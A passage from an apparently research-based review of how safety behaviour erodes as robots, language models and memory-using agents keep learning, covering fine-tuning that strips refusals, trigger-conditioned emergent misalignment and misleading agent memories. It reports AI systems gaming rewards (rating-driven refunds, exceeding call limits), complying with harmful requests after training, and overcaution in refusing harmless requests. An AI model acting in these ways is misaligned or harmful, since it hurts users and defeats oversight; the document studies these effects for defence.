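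In larger networks, the effect of k is also less regular than in this example. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, tried six weights between 0.5 and 100 on a simulated running robot. All six reduced forgetting compared with no penalty, but a larger weight did not always reduce it further.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

The 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is the broadest test of these methods on changing tasks. It uses three simulated robots.

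The HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million training steps, the simulator removes its back or front leg or restores the intact body, for eight stages in all. The Ant has four legs and a speed limit of about 2.6 metres per second. It follows the same schedule but loses two legs at a time. The third robot is an arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies flat. Each robot's safety rule stays the same throughout.

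The researchers compared eight algorithms, with five random seeds each. The baseline is PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy and ignores cost. Three methods come from safe reinforcement learning: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier that grows as excess cost accumulates, and CPPO-PID also adjusts the multiplier in response to the current excess and any rise in cost. Two methods address only forgetting: PPO with EWC, and experience replay, which draws half of each training batch from stored experience.

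The other two methods are the researchers' own. *Safe EWC* combines PPO and EWC with a penalised reward, r − 5c. *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) keeps the original reward but changes how EWC estimates importance, dividing each sample's contribution to F by one plus its cost. EWC then penalises changes less for parameters that mattered mainly during violations.

The table gives averages over tasks and seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a fraction of that task's reward range. Cost is the total that the robot accumulated during training, per visit to a task.

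| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: forgetting | HalfCheetah: cost | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
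| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

On the HalfCheetah, CPO kept safety costs low but forgot more than twice as much as PPO. EWC alone left costs nearly as high as PPO's. Safe EWC had the lowest costs on both running robots, and on the HalfCheetah it also forgot less than every other method except experience replay, which had barely learned to run. Experience replay ran out of memory on the Ant and the arm.

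On the robot arm, Safe EWC succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO, probably partly because of its penalty weight of 5. With that weight, a running robot loses 5 points for each step in violation, but the arm loses 450 points for each step that a mug lies flat. A policy can avoid this penalty by keeping away from the mug, but the mug stands in front of the goal. Two of the other safe methods did no better, succeeding in 12% and 1% of attempts.

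CF-EWC fails because it frees the parameters involved in past violations but has nothing in its objective that moves them towards safer values. The speed reward therefore determines how they change.

Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward into the training loss. Costs then rose, which they suggest was because the term was too weak. But the reported results match those of PPO with EWC in every digit, including the standard deviations, which suggests that the term had no effect. That would happen if the measured cost were added to the loss as a constant, because a constant has no gradient and so cannot change the policy.

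### What these numbers measure

The study shows that safe reinforcement learning methods and continual learning methods each solve only part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that further training erodes a safety constraint.

The forgetting score measures reward, or success for the arm, but not cost, so it can record an improvement when a running robot becomes less safe. For example, if the HalfCheetah forgets the speed limit while its leg is missing and runs faster once the leg is repaired, its reward goes up.

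Cost has the opposite weakness because it accumulates while the robot is still learning, and a robot that runs badly seldom breaks a speed limit. Experience replay had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian mainly because the robot ran slowly. Coursey and colleagues had already attributed part of Safe EWC's low cost to slower running in their 2025 study.

PPO with EWC never received a cost signal, so it had no safe behaviour to lose. Its high cost shows that EWC preserves whatever the policy has learned, including speeding. The safe methods received the cost signal in every task. None of the eight algorithms learned a constraint and then trained without it, which is the sequence that matters most after deployment.

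The results behind these averages also vary widely. On the HalfCheetah, Safe EWC's average cost of 393 has a standard deviation of 452, so the difference from CPO's 496 could be due to chance. Safe EWC's advantage on the Ant is much clearer. On the arm's button task, Safe EWC's cost was 42,172, compared with 8,388 for CPO and 4,296 for plain PPO, which had no safety training and always succeeded at the task.

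The study comes closest to measuring loss of the constraint in its cost curves around task changes. All the methods violated the rule more often at the start of a task. CPO's violations jumped again on the return to the button task, as described in the first section. Safe EWC's did not, but its total cost on that task was five times as high as CPO's, so avoiding the jump did not make it safer there.

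The algorithms were also given the start and end of each task, which EWC needs to store the old parameters at the right moment. A deployed robot would have to detect the change itself. On the other hand, the changes were unusually severe. In the 2025 study, a single policy could handle every condition when the changes in mass or friction were milder, so there was little to forget.

### More direct measurements

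A direct test would train a policy to respect a limit, train it further without the cost signal, and then run it in the original conditions with learning switched off. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends measuring costs in both old and current conditions after a policy adapts. It also recommends testing immediately after each update, because averages over the final policy can hide a temporary failure. The survey cites robot experiments by Josifovski and colleagues that controlled costs and reduced forgetting, though only in the conditions tested. Anisimov and colleagues also check safety on the original task, in a small grid world called Frozen Lake.

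In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) trained small neural networks first in an environment that rewarded following a rule of conduct, then in one that rewarded only completing the task. When the second stage did not replay experience from the first, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. With full replay, the networks still largely followed the rule.

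They also analyse an idealised learner that counts how often each choice has been rewarded. After m lessons that reward following the rule in some situation and n that reward breaking it, the learner breaks it with probability (1 + n)/(2 + n + m). After 100 lessons in following the rule, this probability is about 1%, and 100 lessons in breaking it then raise it to 50%. But the first violation will more likely than not come within the first 12 of the second 100 lessons, when the learner's probability of breaking the rule is still only about 11%. A constraint can therefore fail long before the policy's usual behaviour has changed.

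Shen measured a similar loss in a larger system, an agent built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. Some of its tasks were computing jobs with instructions that limited calls to an outside service. The agent could finish the job within the limit, but exceeding it earned more reward. The agent completed 72.9% of tasks without a violation before reinforcement learning, 25.0% after training on task reward alone, and 91.7% when training also penalised violations. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, 97.9% of attempts on one type of task contained a profitable violation after 128 updates.

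These tasks deliberately rewarded breaking the rule, which tests a constraint more severely than a new reward unrelated to it would. The agent's initial compliance also came from its general training, not from a constrained method such as CPO. Shen found that adding the penalty after the agent had learned the shortcut undid only part of the damage.

Safety violations can increase with further training even when the new data contain none. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) describes a general-purpose robot policy fine-tuned to play air hockey by imitating an expert whose demonstrations were safe. The policy's violations on the physical robot increased as training continued. When a separate safety layer corrected the policy's commands, the robot stayed within the limits at every stage and scored more often. The policy was trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the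 result suggests that safe examples teach a task more reliably than they teach its limits. A policy that drifts slightly from the expert's path reaches states that no demonstration covers.

### When the policy can no longer learn

Protecting old behaviour is useful only while that behaviour is right. If a building manager lowers the office robot's speed limit from 1.0 to 0.6 metres per second, the robot needs to unlearn part of its old constraint. EWC treats the new limit like any other new task. In the one-parameter example, a penalty weight of 99 holds the policy at 0.98 even if the safe value is now θ = −1. Coursey and colleagues point out that their version of EWC adds another penalty after each task, so its resistance to change grows over time.

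Brennan and colleagues calculate a similar effect for their idealised learner. Suppose a designer gives it an initial belief, with the weight of 10,000 observations, that people never approve of some action, when they actually approve 5% of the time. After 1,000 encounters, the learner still takes the action about 0.5% of the time.

Even without any such penalty, a network can gradually become worse at learning from new data, which is called *loss of plasticity*. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, describe networks that eventually learn new tasks significantly worse than freshly initialised ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts an experiment with an ant-like robot on ground whose friction kept changing. With standard PPO, the robot at first adjusted its gait to each change but became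 worse at adjusting as training went on.

A correct cost signal may therefore no longer be enough to keep behaviour safe. The office robot could incur a cost on every trip above 0.6 metres per second and still fail to slow down. Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity can also occur in the same network, which may lose an old constraint and then be slow to relearn it.

Researchers have not identified what causes networks to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *AltNet* (2025) notes that this makes plasticity hard to measure directly, so studies use performance as a proxy. One symptom is a growing share of inactive neurons, and some remedies reset neurons that contribute little. Resetting could also remove their contribution to a rarely used safety response, so the system needs a new safety test afterwards.

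Other results suggest that loss of plasticity depends heavily on the set-up. *MEAL* (2025) found a smaller loss than earlier studies in agents that trained together for over 10 billion steps, possibly because each task had its own output layer. Wang and colleagues eliminated the loss in their tests by storing past experience and processing it with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks can keep their plasticity when conditions change gradually, and that breaking an abrupt change into small steps helps. An operator could therefore lower the speed limit in stages, though the robot would drive above the final limit in the meantime. These experiments all tracked task performance, and none tested how well a policy with reduced plasticity learns a corrected safety rule.

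Even a policy that can still learn may learn too slowly to keep up with changing conditions. The system in Tomashevskiy (2026), *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, compares how fast conditions are likely to change with how fast the agent has recently adapted. When conditions are likely to change faster than the agent has been adapting, the system tightens its limits in advance and overrides actions that break them. In a simulated motorway merge, the complete system, which also adjusts its limits to traffic conditions, had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none. Its protection depends on predicting the change correctly and on a safe action still being available.

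## How much safety training do language models lose when they are trained further?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of a chatbot's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. In published tests, the loss ranges from a few percentage points to most of the refusals, depending on the model, the new task and whether the training includes any protection.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this loss in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories to two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade before and after one pass through popular datasets of everyday instructions.

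| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more, but extra passes through the data did not always do so. Safety fell most on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test that left out these topics could miss much of the decline.

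Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that training only on helpful answers favours helpfulness over harmlessness. Later work has proposed more specific mechanisms.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training changes little more than the start of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "Sure" instead of "I can't help" tends to continue as an answer instead of a refusal. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) credits Qi and co-workers with showing, in a later paper, that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens. If so, fine-tuning only has to change the opening. The 2023 experiments fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share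 of worst-grade answers rose to 87.3% after fine-tuning on ten examples that had no openly harmful content but taught it to obey and to begin by agreeing. Because the examples also taught obedience in general, they do not isolate the effect of the opening.

Refusal may also depend on only a few directions inside the network. Guo and colleagues cite work by Arditi and co-workers that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Guo's team looked for something similar in the parameters and found that about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation in the gradients from safety examples. Gradients from ordinary training data were not concentrated in this way. When the team blocked updates along the safety directions, most of the safety behaviour survived, which is the best support for this explanation.

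Two other studies also found that harmless training can weaken refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that take spoken input but left their ability to detect harmful requests intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and that preserving the geometry of the models' internal representations of refusal prevented much of the loss. These results help locate refusal within a model, but they do not explain why harmless training disturbs it.

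Ji and co-workers try to answer that with a third explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that pretraining has a stronger influence than safety training because it uses far more data, so further training on almost anything lets the model spring back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models by comparing training on the examples that change the parameters most with training on examples that change them moderately. The first group left Qwen2.5-7B's outputs closer to those of its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the second) and further from those of its safety-trained version (0.25, against 0.17). LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

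This is weak evidence for an active pull, because refusals are part of what distinguishes a safety-trained model from its pretrained version, and losing them for any reason would bring the two closer together. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the strongest gradients aligned more closely with the line connecting the two versions. They found correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this support preliminary.

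### Replay compared with other protections

If the loss of safety training is a form of forgetting, methods designed to prevent forgetting should reduce it. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods. The researchers first safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film-review classification or programming. They measured the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, and averaged it over three benchmarks.

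| Method | What it does during or after fine-tuning | Maths: attack success | Reviews: attack success | Code: attack success | Code tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing to protect safety | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | Replays safety prompts with the original model's output scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety prompts with refusals, and adds an unlearning step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
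| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | Keeps internal representations of the new data close to the original model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to parameters that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | Merges the safety-trained and fine-tuned models afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

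The three methods that store safety examples did best. DER (dark experience replay) also stores the *logits*, the scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. It minimises

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · E‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where x is a stored prompt, z holds the old logits, f_θ(x) holds the current ones and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model scored "Sorry" at 9 and "Sure" at 2, and after some fine-tuning the scores are 7 and 5. "Sorry" is still ahead, but these two tokens already add (7 − 9)² + (5 − 2)² = 13 to the penalty. DER can therefore correct a refusal that is weakening before it fails.

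EWC gave much less reliable protection than replay. Its penalty was too weak to preserve refusals during maths training, but it still more than halved the number of programming tasks the model solved. Replay has the advantage of testing how the model responds to harmful requests throughout training.

The film-review results appear to conflict with the idea that safety depends on the first few tokens. The model learned to sort sentences into two classes, so its training concentrated on very short outputs, yet plain fine-tuning on this task did the least damage. This may be because a model trained to label everything also responds to a harmful request with a label, which a judge would count as safe.

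The researchers also replaced 10% of the fine-tuning data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Attack success rose to between 77% and 87% after plain fine-tuning and to between 7% and 17% with A-GEM, but stayed below 6% with DER. LwF's reported attack success rates are identical with and without the harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. In a separate maths test, LwF's rate jumped to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data.

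DER's protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After maths training with some harmful data, the model with DER refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Storing 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised the success rate of attacks on the DER model only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

DER also cut attack success after maths training from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. Alssum and colleagues compared replay with EWC only on LLaMA2-7B.

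Their set-up also favours replay because the stored examples came from the same data that had made the model safe. Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to use safety examples from another project. When they mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 of these into the Alpaca data, the share of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. They attribute the gap to the model's more elaborate original training, which used human feedback as well as examples. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually lack the original safety data too.

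### Medicine, law and code in turn

A system that keeps learning goes through many rounds of fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages a model's refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. With plain fine-tuning, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the medical questions, 61.5 after the legal tasks and 43.6 after programming.

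| Method | Safety score after three domains | Average score on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safety data mixed in (10%) | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad, which removes conflicting gradients | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The order of the domains made little difference. Across all six orders, final scores were between 40.5 and 44.9 with plain fine-tuning and between 83.9 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Results were similar for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with plain fine-tuning and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

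SafeAnchor works on top of LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on for each layer. Refusals can still disappear, because the add-on changes what the layers compute. SafeAnchor limits how the add-on may change, in four steps:

1. It takes 500 safety examples and computes how each would change the add-on's parameters. From these gradients it extracts the few directions that account for most of the variation, and stores them as the columns of a matrix V.
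2. During training on a new domain, it removes the part of each task gradient g that lies along those directions:

   g̃ = g − V Vᵀ g

3. After each domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of its original value, it trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data.
4. It then recomputes the directions on the changed model and merges them with the old ones, ready for the next domain.

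Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the task gradient is g = (2, 1). The overlap is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, so the part of g along v is 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The projection subtracts this part, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. The model can still learn from this example, but a small step no longer moves it along the safety direction.

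Projection accounted for most of SafeAnchor's safety gain. In real layers, strict projection raised the final safety score to 79.6 but reduced the score on the new tasks from 62.7 to 58.3. SafeAnchor therefore restores part of the removed gradient in layers that matter less for safety, which raised the scores to 82.4 on safety and 60.8 on the new tasks. An extra penalty for changing the model's outputs on safety prompts added 1.3 points to the safety score, and the repair step added the last 1.5. The repair step ran in only 3 of 15 cases, once after training on law and twice after training on code, and raised the monitored score by 2.7 points on average.

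SafeAnchor slowed the loss of safety training but did not stop it. When Guo and colleagues added finance and science as fourth and fifth domains, the safety score fell to 81.6 with SafeAnchor and to 24.9 with plain fine-tuning. The SafeAnchor score fell by about two points per domain, and at that rate it would drop below 70 after 11 domains. Guo and colleagues warn that a long enough sequence of domains could use up the directions still free for learning.

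The safety score measures truthfulness and bias as well as refusal. Llama-2's score fell to 43.6. Losing refusal alone could have lowered it by at most 33 points, to about 58, so truthfulness, bias or both must also have become much worse. Examples of refusal do not reinforce truthfulness, which may help explain why mixing in safety data recovered less than half of the loss here, although it worked so well for Alssum and colleagues. The safety data also came from a public dataset, not from Llama-2's original safety training.

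The paper's absolute scores need some caution, and its ranking of the methods is probably more reliable. The starting score of 91.4 is the average of refusal, bias and truthfulness, so truthfulness must have been at least 74 even if the other two were perfect. The newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored only 38 to 50 on the same truthfulness benchmark, though the scoring may differ. The 91.4 average is also the basis for the repair threshold, although the monitor measures only refusals.

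### Choosing which examples to learn from

Replay and SafeAnchor both need a supply of safety examples. Bach and colleagues instead leave out the new examples that do the most damage. They calculate the size of each example's gradient, which measures how much training on that example would change the parameters, and train on the 20% of examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

Their first experiment used 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly for training. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after training on a random selection, and to 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the median size. The examples with large gradients often called for a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Limiting the size of each gradient helped little, so the loss of safety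 comes from particular examples and not just from large training steps.

They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
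| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Median-gradient selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

EWC again protected the models unevenly, halving the rate for Qwen2.5 but barely changing it for LLaMA-3.1. On a second benchmark, LLaMA-3.1 did slightly worse with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). Median-gradient selection reduced the rate on that benchmark to 5.0%. Results also varied widely between stages. For LLaMA-3.1 with median-gradient selection, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average.

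Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The selection also increases the computation required by about 51%. In a deployed system, the filter could discard the feedback that the system most needs, because an example that corrects a serious mistake is likely to have a large gradient.

### Models that train themselves

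The fine-tuning studies so far used datasets that people had chosen. In self-training, a model creates its own practice tasks and learns from its attempts to solve them, so developers have less control over the data. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models that had trained this way, alternately inventing and solving programming problems. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the models' rates of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

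The loss was much greater for requests similar to the training task. Shao and colleagues also asked two of the models, which specialised in programming, to write harmful code. Refusal rates for these requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in one model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other. Guo and colleagues likewise found that programming data overlapped more with the safety directions than medical or legal data did.

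Elasticity does not easily explain these results. Two of the models were base versions, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be chatbots. They had little safety training to revert from, yet their rates of safe answers still fell, from 64.0% to 59.5% and from 64.8% to 57.0%.

Shao and colleagues tested models every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that safety declined gradually, whereas it changed suddenly in an agent that learned through memory. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the smaller base model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

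They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has recently failed. Before this self-training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it started to do so. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites. The share of risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

### Larger and newer models

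Most of these models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and several are old, such as Llama-2, which dates from 2023. The largest model in the self-training study, a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.1, also became less safe after training on planning tasks it had generated. None of the studies measured the loss of refusals in a model comparable to those that leading companies were selling at the end of 2026.

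It is unclear whether larger or newer models would lose more safety training or less. Guo and colleagues cite Ji and co-workers' finding that elasticity grows with model size, which suggests that larger models could lose more. But in Bach and colleagues' tests, the newest model, Qwen3-4B, lost much less than the two older and larger ones. Its developers may also have trained it differently, so a comparison of three models can't separate the effects of age, size and training method.

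### When narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

A model that has lost its safety training answers harmful requests that it should refuse. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, and this is clear in larger models. In 2025, Betley and co-workers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

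Forgetting alone cannot explain why models trained on insecure code become broadly harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control in which models were trained on the same programming requests with secure code. These models did not become broadly harmful, although the training should have interfered with earlier safety training in much the same way. The content of the insecure answers therefore matters, apparently because the model generalises from them to a broader harmful character.

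The two processes may still overlap. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) notes that harmless data can also produce some emergent misalignment, though much less than harmful data, and gives forgetting as a partial explanation. It also cites Soligo et al., who found that a model needs smaller parameter changes to become harmful in general than to become harmful in one narrow area. Training may therefore produce general harmfulness more easily.

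Mixing good examples into the training data suppresses harmful answers in ordinary tests but can fail to suppress them on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code combined with helpful, harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of everyday questions. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave harmful answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. They also reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

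The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no harmful answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was for fishing. The model had learned to behave differently in the two contexts. Replay can preserve a model's behaviour in the contexts that the replayed examples cover, but it does not remove what the model learns from the new data about other contexts.

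Qi and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar split. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary safety examples and 100 harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words and were paired with harmful answers. On a normal safety test, 4.2% of the model's answers got the worst grade, but 63.3% did when the prompts included the nonsense words. Safety tests of an updated model should therefore include prompts that resemble its recent training data.

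Good examples reduced harmful answers more when they came after the insecure code than when they were mixed with it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, which was about ten times the rate without the instruction but far below the rates after mixed training. A system that learns continuously may have no final stage with only good examples, because good and bad examples arrive together.

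The choice of examples to mix in also matters. Kaczér and colleagues found that randomly chosen harmless data reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made the models' answers less coherent. Choosing answers that were likely under a safe model but unlikely under deliberately misaligned models gave the best overall results of the methods they compared, and the models could still learn harmless new tasks. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in a model's statements about itself also worked better than ordinary harmless data.

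Another defence, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model that it is malicious. Producing the harmful examples then counts as following instructions, so training on them is less likely to make the model harmful in general. This worked in ordinary tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions could still bring out the harmful behaviour, including one that told the model to be a direct, honest assistant.

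## Can an agent become less safe through its memory and tools, with its weights unchanged?

An agent built on a language model can become less safe even if its weights don't change after release. Its behaviour depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and an agent that keeps records of past work can change its prompt with every task.

### How an agent learns from its own records

After each task, the agent condenses what it did and the feedback it received into a short record, and adds this to a memory M. When a new task x arrives, it retrieves the most similar records, M(x), and puts them in its prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the resulting output as

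y = π_θ([x; M(x)]).

The parameters θ never change, but the output for the same task can change whenever M does.

Suppose a customer-service agent tries to earn high ratings, and its memory holds six conversations about returns. In three it explained the shop's policy and got two stars each time, and in the other three it gave a refund and got five. A new customer asks, "What is your exchange policy?" The search adds all six records to the prompt, where refunds have the best ratings, and the agent issues a refund. If the customer gives five stars, that conversation joins the memory as a fourth example. In one of their tests, Shao and colleagues saw an agent respond to this question with a refund.

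They also followed a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds of simulated conversation, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

An agent can reuse tools in the same way. It writes a small program for one task, stores it with a description, and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. It can also download code written by other people.

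### Memory experiments

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of fixing software bugs, it solved 60% of 50 problems, up from 46%. But it refused only 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of these requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a second experiment, they wrote misleading histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, the agent had been rewarded for an action that would be wrong for the next query. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the histories, but with them an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 failed 14. Gemini advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned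 good ratings before. Since the histories were written to mislead, the experiment doesn't measure how often real ones would cause unsafe answers.

Telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. Unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% with no loss of bug-fixing ability.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 11 newer models. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across those models.

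| Domain | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory accounts for nearly all the unsafe answers in customer service but only some of those in sales, where the models often answered unsafely even without it. Shao and colleagues suggest that medical and financial queries activate safety training more strongly because they involve obvious danger or crime.

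The reminder's effect varied by model and domain. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0% but left them at 100% in customer service. For Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS, unsafe answers in sales rose from 80% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any domain, with or without memory, so not all models are susceptible to misleading records of this kind.

### Ordinary experience and longer runs

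Harmless records can also weaken safety. Zhao and colleagues filled the memories of seven models with experience from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on three safety benchmarks. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the misleading histories.

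A longer prompt can itself affect a model, so the researchers replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% when it used records it had gathered during the test period. The difference therefore came from the content of the records. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to records that show how to complete tasks but not when to decline them.

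Part of the increase comes from the models becoming more competent rather than less cautious. In 18% to 39% of the new failures on household tasks, depending on the model, the records had mainly fixed formatting errors that had previously stopped the model from carrying out the harmful request.

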